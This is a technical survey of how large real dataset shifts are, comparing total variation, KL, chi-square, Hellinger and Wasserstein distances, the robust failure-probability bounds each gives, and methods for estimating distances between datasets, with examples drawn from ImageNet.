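# How large real dataset shifts are in divergence and transport distance

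## Dataset shifts and the distances used to measure them

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to test a statistical model and the data the model is later applied to. A classifier that errs on 5% of its test images may err on 10% of the next batch, or on half of it, and the test result alone is not enough to predict which. Researchers in statistics, operations research and machine learning address this problem with robust guarantees. They choose a measure of distance between probability distributions, then bound the model's failure rate on every distribution within a set distance of the test data. The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on how that set distance compares with the shifts that occur in practice.

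ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, provides a clear example of dataset shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set by repeating the steps that had produced the first. They took photographs from Flickr, the original source, kept to a similar range of upload dates, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. The classifier that did best on the old images got 82.9% of them right, but only 72.2% of the new ones. With 10,000 new images, the 95% confidence interval is about one percentage point either side of the measured accuracy, so sampling error cannot explain the drop. Later models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 88.4% on the old images and 81.4% on the new ones for the image model of that name.

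Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop in accuracy to a "distribution gap" but did not measure it, which leaves open how far apart the two datasets are and what someone who had seen only the first could have guaranteed about the second. They noted that neither distribution has a precise definition, and that it is hard to argue whether two high-dimensional distributions are exactly the same.

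### Kinds of shift

The source distribution, P, produced the test data. The target distribution, Q, produces the data the model is used on later. A draw from either consists of an input X, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and an outcome Y, such as the correct label or the diagnosis. The failure probability is the chance that the model fails on a draw, written p under the source and q under the target. For the best ImageNet classifier in 2019, the measured values are p = 0.171 and q = 0.278.

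A natural shift arises in the world or in the way people collect data. An artificial shift is one that an experimenter makes deliberately, for instance by blurring images or adding noise. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 natural and artificial conditions and found that robustness to artificial shifts is at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. A guarantee that covers added noise therefore gives little assurance about a new set of photographs.

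Shifts also differ in which part of the data changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change, for example to include more night-time pictures or older patients. Under conditional shift, the outcome changes for the same input. This can happen even with photographs, because labels come from people following a procedure. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compares two efforts to relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as its test set. According to one, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, and according to the other, 15.7% are. The two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. Both use the same photographs, so the disagreement comes entirely from the labelling.

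Real shifts often change both the distribution of inputs and the odds of each label given an input. A change in how common each class is, for example, usually does both. Papers also differ in their terms. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses "covariate shift" more narrowly than usual, for a change that alters each input but keeps its label.

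### Four distances built from a ratio

Most of the distances in use start from the density ratio t = Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more often an outcome x turns up in the target than in the source. An f-divergence averages some function of this ratio over the source:

D_f(Q‖P) = Σ P(x) f(t(x))

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so that two identical distributions get the value 0, and for continuous data an integral replaces the sum. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, set out the general theory. Four choices of f matter here:

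- Total variation distance, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, equals ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with f(t) = t ln t, equals Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)).
- Chi-square divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², equals Σ (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x).
- Squared Hellinger distance, with f(t) = ½(√t − 1)², equals ½ Σ (√Q(x) − √P(x))².

Total variation is the easiest to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over draws from the target. It splits along the lines of the last section, since the divergence between the full distributions equals the divergence between the input distributions plus the average, over target inputs, of the divergence between the outcome distributions given the input. Chi-square divergence is the largest value that can be reached by taking a bounded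 numerical measurement on the data, squaring the change in its mean from source to target, and dividing by its variance under the source.

Suppose a source coin lands heads with probability 0.1 and a target coin with probability 0.2. The density ratio is 2 for heads and 8/9 for tails. Total variation is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. KL divergence is 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(8/9), about 0.044. Chi-square is 0.1²/0.1 + 0.1²/0.9, about 0.111, and squared Hellinger distance is about 0.010. The last column of the table instead uses a source coin that never lands heads and a target coin that lands heads with probability 0.01.

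| Distance | Heads 0.1 in source, 0.2 in target | Largest possible value | Heads 0 in source, 0.01 in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 1 | 0.010 |
| KL divergence | 0.044 | infinite | infinite |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.111 | infinite | infinite |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.010 | 1 | 0.005 |

The same pair of coins thus lies at 0.111 or 0.010 depending on the distance, and a number can't be interpreted without knowing its convention. All divergences below put the target first and use natural logarithms, chi-square has no extra factor, and squared Hellinger distance has a factor of ½. Published work varies on all of these points. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) defines total variation without the ½, so it runs from 0 to 2. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) use a Hellinger convention with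 a maximum of 2. Other work uses the unsquared Hellinger distance, which is 0.100 rather than 0.010 for the first pair of coins. With base-2 logarithms, the KL value of 0.044 becomes 0.064.

KL divergence and chi-square also depend on the order of the two distributions. With the source first, KL divergence for the first pair of coins falls to 0.037 and chi-square falls to 0.0625. For the second pair, KL divergence falls from infinity to 0.010.

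### Things the source never produces

The infinite values in the table come from one term in Sason and Verdú's general formula. This term multiplies the target probability of outcomes that the source never produces by the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. The limit is ½ for total variation and squared Hellinger distance. For KL divergence, f(t)/t is ln t, which grows without bound, and for chi-square it grows faster still. Both divergences are therefore infinite if the target gives any positive probability, however small, to outcomes that the source never produces.

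Kumar and colleagues conclude that divergences are unsuitable for measuring out-of-distribution shifts, which they define as having no overlap with the original data. This conclusion doesn't clearly apply to a case like the rebuilt ImageNet. The new photographs came from the same site and about the same years, and were collected using the same instructions. Nothing suggests that they include a kind of picture the first collection could never have contained. The objection is stronger when a hospital installs a new scanner, or when a vehicle tested only in summer drives in snow.

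Outcomes that are nearly impossible in the source also cause problems, and they affect chi-square much more than KL divergence. If an outcome has probability one in a million in the source and one in a hundred in the target, total variation is 0.01 and KL divergence is about 0.08, but chi-square is about 100. Using chi-square therefore requires knowing a good deal about the rarest events in the test data.

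### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance takes a different approach, since it asks how far apart the data points themselves lie. Kuhn and colleagues describe the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan says how much sand to move from each place in the source pile to each place in the target pile, and the distance is the average length of the move under the best plan:

W₁(P, Q) = min over plans γ of Σ γ(x, x′) d(x, x′)

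Here γ(x, x′) is the share of the sand that goes from x to x′, and d is a distance between data points that the user must supply.

On a line, the best plan matches the points in order. Suppose the source puts probability one third on each of the points 0, 2 and 4 metres, and the target puts one third on each of 1, 3 and 8 metres. The plan moves 0 to 1, 2 to 3 and 4 to 8, so W₁ = (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2 metres. No source point is also a target point, so total variation and squared Hellinger distance are at their maximum of 1 and the other two divergences are infinite. If the last target point moves from 8 to 80 metres, W₁ rises to 26 metres, but the four f-divergences don't change because they don't depend on how far apart the points are.

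Wasserstein distance is finite whether or not the distributions overlap, as long as the average distances involved are finite. But its value depends on d. In the example, switching from metres to centimetres changes 2 into 200. There are many more ways to choose d for images. It might compare pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1 or of 0 to 255, or compare the outputs of another neural network. The exponent can also vary. The version called W₂ averages squared distances and then takes the square root, which gives about 2.45 metres for the same points.

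The Wasserstein distance can also be infinite, depending on the choice of d. Kumar and colleagues wanted to certify classifiers against changes in colour, hue or brightness, so they measured the distance between two images by the size of the adjustment that turns one into the other. They set it to infinity if no such adjustment exists or if the labels differ. Under this d, two collections of different photographs are infinitely far apart, and so are any two datasets with different proportions of each class. A Wasserstein radius for colour shift therefore doesn't apply to the rebuilt ImageNet.

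### Balls, radii and useless bounds

A robust guarantee gives an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for every distribution Q within a certain distance of P. This set of distributions is called a ball, and the maximum distance is its radius. The next section gives the formulas for the bound.

Which distributions a ball excludes depends on the distance used to define it. A KL or chi-square ball of any finite radius contains no distribution that can produce outcomes the ball's centre cannot, and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) therefore criticises such balls for omitting too many relevant distributions. The objection is strongest when the ball is centred on the sample itself. As Chen and Paschalidis (2020) point out in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, the ball then contains only reweightings of the observed examples. It excludes,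 for instance, any distribution that could produce a new photograph. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid this problem in their Hellinger certificates by centring the ball on the unknown distribution behind the sample and allowing for sampling error separately. Estimating a distance from two finite datasets raises the same problem, which a later section covers.

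An upper bound on failure probability can be vacuous or uninformative. A vacuous bound is at or near 1, so it rules out little or nothing. An uninformative bound is below 1 but still far above the failure rate that the application can accept. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 cases under the source distribution and its operator can tolerate two failures in 1,000. Within a total variation radius of 0.1, the failure probability can reach 0.101, because no event's probability may change by more than the radius. This bound is far from vacuous, but the operator can't tell from it whether the failure rate will stay within tolerance. Weber and colleagues present their certificates for ImageNet as the first non-vacuous ones of their kind, but whether a non-vacuous bound is low enough to act on depends on the application.

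### What a summary can reveal

Nobody can write down the distribution of all photographs, but anyone can count errors. The data-processing inequality connects the two. For any function g of the data, and any f-divergence,

D_f(Q_g‖P_g) ≤ D_f(Q‖P)

where P_g and Q_g are the distributions of g(X, Y) under the source and the target. Throwing away detail can make two distributions harder to tell apart, never easier. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) applies the inequality to the simplest summary, whether or not some event occurred, which reduces each distribution to a coin. If the event is failure, the coins have probabilities p and q, and the divergence between them cannot exceed the divergence between the full distributions. This floor is the implied minimum divergence.

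The lower bound can be well below the true value. Suppose a classifier fails on 10% of source images, while 45% are daytime successes and 45% are night-time successes. In the target, 20% are failures, 10% are daytime successes and 70% are night-time successes. Over these three outcomes, the total variation distance is 0.35 and the KL divergence is about 0.30. If only failures are recorded, the comparison reduces to the two coins from before, with a total variation distance of 0.10 and a KL divergence of 0.044. A very large shift can also leave the failure rate unchanged.

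No such rule holds for Wasserstein distance under arbitrary summaries, because a function can stretch distances as well as shrink them. Converting metres to centimetres, for example, multiplies every distance by 100. An error count therefore gives no lower bound on a Wasserstein distance unless one also knows how sharply the model's behaviour changes between nearby inputs.

A lower bound on an f-divergence is enough to rule out some guarantees. The failure rate of the best 2019 classifier rose from 0.171 on the original ImageNet test set to 0.278 on the rebuilt one, so, sampling error aside, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.107. A guarantee with a total variation radius of 0.05 around the original distribution would not have covered the rebuilt set.

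## What a given radius does to a failure probability

A robust guarantee replaces the measured failure probability p with q, the highest failure probability under any distribution in the ball of radius r. For an f-divergence, q depends only on p and r. For Wasserstein distance, q also depends on how close the successful cases lie to failure.

### Reduction to two coins

Let A be the set of cases on which the model fails, so that P(A) = p. Let Q be any distribution in the ball, with failure probability q and density ratio t. Now flatten the ratio. Give every case in A the ratio q/p, which is the source average of t over A, and give every other case the ratio (1 − q)/(1 − p). The flattened distribution still fails with probability q. Since f is convex, replacing t by its averages can't increase the divergence, so the flattened distribution is also in the ball. It is therefore enough to search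 among distributions that multiply all failures by one factor and all successes by another. The worst case is the largest q that satisfies

p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ r

The left side is the divergence between a coin with probability p of heads and a coin with probability q of heads. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) proves the reduction this way and calls the step from p to q "event inflation". Earlier, Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) found the same two-valued ratio while studying the probability of very large losses in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*. The bound is exact because the flattened distribution reaches it, so only extra assumptions about the shift can lower it.

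### The formulas and what they give at radius 0.1

Solving the inequality for each distance gives:

- Total variation: q = p + r.
- Chi-square: q = p + √(r p(1 − p)).
- KL divergence: q is the larger solution of q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r, which has no closed form but is easy to find numerically.
- Squared Hellinger distance: q = p + 2(1 − r)√(r(2 − r))√(p(1 − p)) + r(2 − r)(1 − 2p).

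The last formula is the classification-error certificate of Weber and colleagues, who write it with the unsquared distance ρ, so r = ρ². They treat the square root of each density as a vector of length one. The cosine of the angle θ between the two vectors is then 1 − ρ². If p = sin²(a), the worst q is sin²(a + θ), and expanding the sine gives the formula. Solving the two-coin inequality gives the same expression, so this certificate is also exact for failure probabilities.

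Published formulas also depend on how the divergence is defined. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) applies the two-coin reduction to prediction sets. Its chi-square formula has 2r where the one above has r, because it defines the chi-square divergence with a factor of ½. In the convention used here, a prediction set needs about 98.6% coverage on the source to keep 95% coverage throughout a chi-square ball of radius 0.1.

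The table gives the worst q for three source failure probabilities.

| Distance and radius | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| KL divergence 0.1 | 0.257 | 0.0375 | 0.0119 |
| Chi-square 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.0110 | 0.00032 |
| Hellinger distance 0.1 (squared, 0.01) | 0.200 | 0.0297 | 0.0202 |
| Squared Hellinger distance 0.1 | 0.487 | 0.215 | 0.191 |

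The rows can't be compared directly, because a radius of 0.1 allows a different set of shifts in each. Chi-square gives by far the smallest worst case for rare failures, but its ball excludes the earlier example of a shift from one in a million to one in a hundred, which the KL ball includes. A chi-square ball large enough to include that shift has a worst case of at least 0.01. The small number in the table is useful only if there is good reason to think that the chi-square divergence of the real shift is below 0.1.

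All of these bounds are below 1. For p = 0.001, the bound reaches 1 only at a radius of 0.999 in total variation, 0.97 in squared Hellinger distance, 6.9 in KL divergence or 999 in chi-square. But most of the bounds are too loose to be informative. At p = 0.001, even the KL bound of 0.0375 is far above the failure rate of 0.002 that the operator in the earlier example could tolerate.

### Why rare failures do not stay rare

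Distances differ in how much they grow when probability moves onto a rare event. Raising a failure probability from p to 0.01 gives a total variation distance of about 0.01, whether p is one in a million or one in a billion. The main term in the KL divergence is 0.01 ln(0.01/p), which grows only logarithmically as p shrinks. The chi-square divergence is about 0.0001/p, which grows in proportion to 1/p.

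Birghila and colleagues derive how q behaves as p goes to zero with the radius r fixed. If f(t)/t levels off for large t, as it does for squared Hellinger distance, q approaches a positive constant. Total variation falls outside their assumptions, but q still approaches a constant, equal to r. For KL divergence, q shrinks like r/ln(1/p), and for chi-square, like √(rp).

In the KL row, the bound depends on the logarithm of the source failure probability, so it falls slowly. Making failures a thousand times rarer, from 0.001 to 0.000001, lowers it by a factor of only about three. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 at a KL radius of 0.1 would take a source failure probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁹, which no test could establish.

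Lam and Li (2019), in *Parametric Scenario Optimization under Limited Data*, use the fact that a limit on the failure probability throughout a divergence ball is equivalent to a stricter limit at its centre. To keep the failure probability at or below 1% everywhere within radius 0.1, the source failure probability must be at most 0.00084 for chi-square and 0.00000017 for KL divergence. For total variation and Hellinger distance, no source failure probability is low enough, because the failure probability can exceed 1% within that radius even if it is zero at the source. A test with no failures needs about 3,600 independent cases to support the chi-square limit with 95% confidence, and about 18 million to support the KL limit.

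The other way to meet a strict requirement is to shrink the ball. If q may be at most twice p, and p is 0.001, the radius can be at most 0.001 in total variation or chi-square, 0.00039 in KL divergence and 0.000086 in squared Hellinger distance. These limits shrink roughly in proportion to p, so for p of one in a million they are about 1,000 times smaller.

The same difficulty arises with extreme events. In *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) study quantities such as the wind speed that a skyscraper will meet once in 1,000 years. They show that a KL ball around a standard model typically contains distributions with infinite mean or variance, however small its radius, and call such worst-case analyses "neither useful nor interesting". A chi-square ball has a milder effect but still makes large events much more likely. Birghila and colleagues fitted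 a model to 2,167 large Danish fire insurance claims, in which the probability of a claim above x falls roughly as x to the power −2.03. Under their formula, the worst-case probability in a chi-square ball falls only as x to the power −1.0, close to the point at which the average claim becomes infinite. In a KL ball it falls as 1/ln x.

A small measured divergence is weak evidence about rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves this with an example. The source is an exponential distribution with mean 1. The target is the same except that a share 2/N of its probability is shifted right by ln N + D. With N = 1,000,000 and D = 5, the KL divergence is at most 0.000017 and the Wasserstein distance at most 0.00004. Yet the probability of exceeding ln N + D, about 18.8, rises from about 7 in a billion to 2 in a million, a factor of about 300. The paper notes that its result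 does not rule out very conservative forecasts of rare failures.

### Capping the density ratio

Rare failures stay rare if no outcome is more than c times as likely in the target as in the source. A failure with source probability p then has target probability q ≤ cp, however small p is. With c = 2, source probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.000001 become at most 0.2, 0.002 and 0.000002.

Power divergences, which average tᵅ for some α above 1, fill the range between KL divergence and the cap. They approach KL divergence as α falls towards 1, and chi-square is the case α = 2. Birghila and colleagues call this family "Hellinger divergence", but it is different from the Hellinger distance that Weber and colleagues use. For small p, the worst case shrinks in proportion to p^((α − 1)/α), which is the square root of p for chi-square and p^0.9 for α = 10. At radius 0.1 and p of one in a million,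 the worst case for α = 10 is about four in a million. As α grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the worst case becomes proportional to p, as it is under a cap.

The cap is hard to justify because it has to hold for every failure event, including those too rare to appear in the test data. A single kind of failure that occurs in the target but never in the source makes c infinite. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) offers a weaker version, which considers only events with probability at least ε in the target and the smallest fraction of that probability they could have had in the source. If that fraction is at least one half, a failure that reaches probability ε in the target had probability at least ε/2 in the source, so a large enough test would probably have found it. The paper concedes that the fraction may be zero in most cases of practical interest, because the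 target may contain things that never occurred in the source.

### Hellinger certificates on images and text

Weber and colleagues applied their certificate to two image datasets, ImageNet and the ten-class CIFAR-10, and two text datasets, Yelp reviews and SNLI, which contains sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another. The models were large neural networks, including EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet and the language model BERT on Yelp. The method can handle models of this size because it needs only the mean and variance of a model's loss on source data, and no information about its internal workings. For each dataset they plotted upper and lower bounds on the loss against the Hellinger distance.

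The formula indicates at what distances such curves are useful. The best classifier that Recht and colleagues tested had an error rate of 0.171 on the original ImageNet test set. For p = 0.171, the bound is 0.29 at Hellinger distance 0.1, 0.57 at 0.3 and 0.83 at 0.5, and it reaches 1 at 0.77. Sampling error adds to the bound. At the certificates' 99% confidence level, the inequality that Weber and colleagues use for the mean allows the true failure probability to exceed the measured one by 0.036 on Yelp's 2,000 test cases. That margin matters little for a classifier that errs 17% of the time, but it is 36 times a failure probability of 0.001.

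To compare the certificate with the error that shifts actually cause, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 shifted class distributions for CIFAR-10 and Yelp by thinning out some classes, removing others and adding classes the model had not seen. For shifts of this kind, they could compute both the Hellinger distance and the resulting classification error. The errors lay within the certified bounds, with a clear gap between them and the certificate. Weber and colleagues explain that random shifts are unlikely to hit the worst case, and that the certificate also covers every other kind of shift at the same distance, including changes in what each class looks like.

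A small calculation suggests that the second reason can matter a great deal. If a classifier errs on 5% of a test set with ten equally common classes, and one class is then removed, the Hellinger distance is 0.23 and the certificate allows an error rate of up to 27%. But each remaining class is only 10/9 times as common as before, so the error rate can't exceed 5.6%, the bound given by the density-ratio cap. The certificate's bound is much higher because it also covers other shifts within the same distance.

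The certificate was much tighter in another of their experiments. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour revealed the label in the source data, reversed the colours in part of the target data, and found that the classifier relied on colour. If such a classifier never errs on the original colouring and always errs on the reversed one, the formula gives exactly the observed error rate, because the whole shift then causes failures, as the worst case assumes.

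### Wasserstein balls and the distance to failure

Under Wasserstein distance, the worst case moves cases into the failure region instead of reweighting them. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, derive the general result. Write d(x, A) for the distance from a case x to the nearest failure. The radius is a budget for average movement, and the most damaging way to spend it is on the cases closest to failure. The worst case is

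q = P(d(X, A) ≤ u)

where u is the distance at which moving every case within u of failure uses up the budget exactly. If several cases lie at exactly that distance, the budget may stretch to only some of them. Lam and Li describe the contrast with divergences neatly: a divergence ball tightens the tolerance, and a Wasserstein ball enlarges the failure set.

The bound is 1, and therefore vacuous, once the radius reaches the average of d(X, A) over the source, because a shift of that size can move every case into the failure region.

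Suppose a braking system has ten equally likely test cases, in which the vehicle stops with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 metres to spare, and 0 metres counts as a failure. Then p = 0.1. A radius of 0.1 metres allows a total shift of 1 metre across the ten cases, which is enough to make the 1-metre case fail, so q = 0.2. A radius of 0.3 metres allows a total of 3 metres, so the 2-metre case fails too and q = 0.3. With a radius of 0.5 metres, 2 metres are left for the 3-metre case, which is enough to move two thirds of its probability to failure, and q is about 0.37. At a radius of 4.5 metres, which is the average margin, the bound is 1.

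*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) describes the same ordering for data samples. Points already in the unsafe set do not move, and the nearest safe points move first. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) gives the corresponding check for a required failure limit. For a limit of 30% in the braking example, the check adds the three smallest margins, 0, 1 and 2, and divides by ten. The limit holds for any radius below the result, 0.3 metres.

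Under this distance, the rarity of failures does not by itself keep q small. If failures have probability one in a million and every other case lies 1 metre from failure, a radius of 0.1 metres raises q to about 0.1. If the other cases lie 100 metres away, the same radius raises q to only about 0.001. For a given radius, q depends mainly on this margin, which a failure count doesn't measure.

Image classifiers usually have a small average margin in pixel distance, because tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make an ordinary neural network misclassify most images. Two different photographs usually differ by far more than this margin. A pixel-based radius large enough to cover a new set of photographs would therefore probably give a bound of 1.

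One remedy is to change the model. Kumar and colleagues randomly adjust each input before classifying it, so that nearby inputs produce overlapping sets of adjusted images and the model's accuracy can't change abruptly between them. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the accuracy of the randomised model falls by at most erf(r/(2√2 σ)) within a Wasserstein radius r, where erf is the error function. This limit is 0.10 at a radius of a quarter of σ and 0.38 at a radius of σ. On CIFAR-10 with small hue shifts, the certified accuracy almost matched what a noise-trained model achieved under random shifts. As with total variation, however, the limit is the same whatever p is. A randomised model that fails once in 1,000 cases could fail in about 100 of them at a radius of a quarter of σ without violating the bound.

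## Estimating the distance between two datasets

The bounds in the last section hold for every target within the radius, so applying one to a real target requires an upper bound on its distance from the source. A lower bound can only show that a radius is too small. Most methods for comparing two datasets give either a lower bound or a number that is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound.

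Part of the reason is that no method can give a useful upper bound on total variation for continuous data without assumptions about the two distributions, as Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*. If a method's upper bound is correct at least 95% of the time for any two distributions, then on continuous data it must return 1, the largest possible value, at least 95% of the time, even when the two distributions are identical. This is because two finite samples of continuous data share no points, so they could also have come from distributions that never produce the same value. More data doesn't help, and the limit applies whether each data point is a single number or an image.

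The limit also applies to the other f-divergences. If the KL divergence is D, total variation is at most √(1 − e^(−D)), which is below 1 for any finite D. A finite upper bound on KL divergence would therefore give the kind of bound on total variation that the theorem rules out. The same argument rules out a finite bound on chi-square and a bound below 1 on squared Hellinger distance.

The theorem does not apply to data with a limited number of possible values, but such data can still require very large samples. Hore and Barber cite results showing that, with K possible values, estimating total variation takes many more than K/ln K points, and distinguishing identical distributions from clearly different ones takes on the order of K^(2/3). A questionnaire with 20 yes/no questions has about a million possible answer sheets, so these figures are roughly 76,000 and 10,000, up to constant factors.

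### The implied minimum divergence

Lower bounds are much easier to get. Pick an event before looking at the data, and measure how often it happens in each dataset. If the event is a model's failure, with rates p and q, the data-processing inequality gives

D_f(Q‖P) ≥ p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The right side is the implied minimum divergence, which is also the smallest radius that could include the target.

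If a classifier's error rate rises from 5% on the source to 10% on the target, the total variation distance between the two datasets is at least 0.05. The KL divergence is at least 0.1 ln 2 + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.95), about 0.021, and chi-square is at least 0.05²/(0.05 × 0.95), about 0.053. Squared Hellinger distance is at least 0.0046.

Even these floors are too large to rule out an unacceptable rate of rare failures. With the floors as radii, a second kind of failure with source probability 0.001 could reach a target probability of 0.051 under total variation, 0.013 under KL divergence and 0.008 under chi-square. All three are above the 0.002 that the operator in the earlier example could accept, and the true radius may be larger than the floor.

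Sampling error lowers the floor somewhat. With 1,000 cases in each dataset, the rise from 5% to 10% supports a total variation of at least 0.031 at 95% confidence, and with 10,000 cases in each, at least 0.044. Putting a source rate of p = 0 into the formula makes KL divergence infinite, but zero failures in 1,000 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. If the target rate is 10%, a source rate of 0.3% gives a KL floor of 0.26.

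The floor is valid only if the model was not fitted to the source test items. A model that has memorised those items makes no errors on them, but might err on 10% of fresh items from the same distribution. The formula would then give a total variation of at least 0.10 between a distribution and itself. Choosing the best of many models by their scores on one test set has a similar but weaker effect. Using a new source sample that played no part in fitting or choosing the model avoids the problem.

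Two distributions with known densities show how far a lower bound can fall below the true distance. Suppose a measurement has a standard normal distribution in the source and the same distribution shifted up by half a standard deviation in the target. The middle column below uses a model that fails whenever the measurement exceeds 1.645, so its failure rate rises from 5% on the source to 12.6% on the target. The last column uses the best possible rule for guessing which distribution a point came from. The next part explains this rule.

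| Distance | Exact value | Floor from the failure rate | Floor from the best guessing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.197 | 0.076 | 0.197 |
| KL divergence | 0.125 | 0.044 | 0.079 |
| Chi-square | 0.284 | 0.122 | 0.162 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

### Classifiers that tell the datasets apart

The failure of one model is seldom the event whose probability changes most. A common way to find an event whose probability changes more is to train a second classifier to tell the two datasets apart. The analyst pools equal numbers of source and target points, labels each by its origin, trains the classifier on part of the pool and measures its accuracy a on the rest. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that total variation is at least 2a − 1, which is twice the classifier's advantage over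 chance.

To prove this, let A be the set of points that the classifier assigns to the target. Its accuracy a is the average of Q(A), the share of target points it gets right, and 1 − P(A), the share of source points it gets right. Hence 2a − 1 = Q(A) − P(A), which can't exceed the total variation distance. The best possible classifier assigns a point to the target whenever the target density is higher than the source density, and its 2a − 1 equals the total variation distance. In the normal example, this classifier puts the cutoff halfway between the two means, which gives an accuracy of 59.9% and a total variation of 0.197.

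Lu and colleagues tried the method on three synthetic pairs of datasets. The classifier's accuracy was 0.499 for identical distributions, 0.531 for a difference confined to one region and 0.649 for a large difference. Ignoring sampling error, these accuracies give lower bounds on the distance of 0, 0.062 and 0.298. Low accuracy alone doesn't show whether the shift is small or the classifier is weak.

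A classifier's accuracy at the usual cutoff of 0.5 can hide a shift completely. In *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, Michel and Näf (2020) drew 10,000 points with 12 features from a normal source distribution, and 10,000 from a target in which 1% of points came from a cluster three standard deviations away in two of the features. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored each point by how likely it was to come from the target. At a cutoff of 0.5, it flagged 4,879 source points and 4,850 target points as target, no better than chance. At 0.7, it flagged 13 source points and 75 target points, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0009). Searching for a good cutoff on the same data would overstate the difference, so Michel and Näf also give a lower bound that allows for the search.

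We know the densities in this example, so we can check the floors. The counts at the higher cutoff give a total variation of at least 0.006, before any allowance for sampling error, and the exact value is 0.0097. For chi-square, the counts give a floor of 0.03, while the exact value is about 6,600. The floor is so low because a count of flagged points doesn't measure how unlikely each point is under the source. The distant cluster is only 1% of the target, but its points are so unlikely under the source that they dominate the chi-square.

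Real datasets often have the opposite problem, because a classifier can separate them too easily. Two hospitals' scans may differ in file compression or in a printed marker in one corner. A classifier that uses the marker may reach 95% accuracy, which implies a total variation of at least 0.9. This lower bound is correct, but any certificate with a radius that large is close to vacuous, even if the marker has no effect on the diagnostic model.

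### Bins and ranks

A classifier's decision splits the data into two groups, while binning splits it into many. The estimate comes from applying the divergence formula to the proportion of each dataset in each bin. Even if these proportions are exact, the result is a lower bound on the true divergence, and it rises as the bins are subdivided.

Sampling noise instead raises the estimate. If the source and target distributions are identical and an analyst sorts 1,000 points from each into 100 equally likely bins, chance differences between the counts produce an estimated total variation of about 0.18. With 10,000 points from each, the estimate is still about 0.06. The expected value is roughly √(K/(πn)) for K bins and n points per dataset. Ten bins for each of ten features make ten billion bins, and nearly all of them are empty in any realistic dataset.

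Stein and de Frutos (2026), in *Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics*, use ranks as bins. The rank of a target point is the number of K random source points that lie at or below it. If the two distributions are identical, every rank from 0 to K is equally likely. The f-divergence between the actual distribution of ranks and this uniform one is a lower bound on the true f-divergence, and rises towards it as K grows. In the normal example with K = 1, the rank is 1 if the target point exceeds the source point and 0 otherwise. It is 1 with probability 0.638, so the lower bound on total variation is 0.138, compared with a true value of 0.197.

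A larger K brings the lower bound closer to the true distance but makes the bound harder to estimate. For total variation with K = 10 and 10,000 points from each dataset, Stein and de Frutos guarantee only that the average error is below about 0.28. Typical errors are probably much smaller, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful when the distance is 0.2.

For data with several features, they average the result over random one-dimensional projections, which gives another lower bound. In tests with 2, 5 and 10 features, their estimator came close to the true KL divergence with fewer points than a neural network needed. But unlike in real data, every feature in those tests was independent of the others in both distributions, so the method could add up one-dimensional results instead of averaging projections.

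### Density ratios and variational estimates

Other methods estimate the density ratio t(x) directly, and then average f(t) over the source. Variational methods search over functions instead. For KL divergence, the formula is

D(Q‖P) = max over functions g of { average of g over the target − ln(average of e^g over the source) }

Any function g gives a lower bound on the divergence, and a neural network can search for a g that makes the bound high. If g may depend only on whether the model failed, the best g recovers the implied minimum divergence. In the 5% to 10% example, that g equals 0.747 on failures and 0 elsewhere. If g may depend on more than whether the model failed, the network can find a higher bound, but it can also fit noise in the samples. The bound is valid only if the analyst computes it on held-out data and allows for sampling error.

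Weber and colleagues, whose Hellinger certificates require a radius, wrote in 2022 that estimating f-divergences for practical problems "remains largely an open problem". Later work has produced better estimators and error rates, but each depends on conditions that are hard to check.

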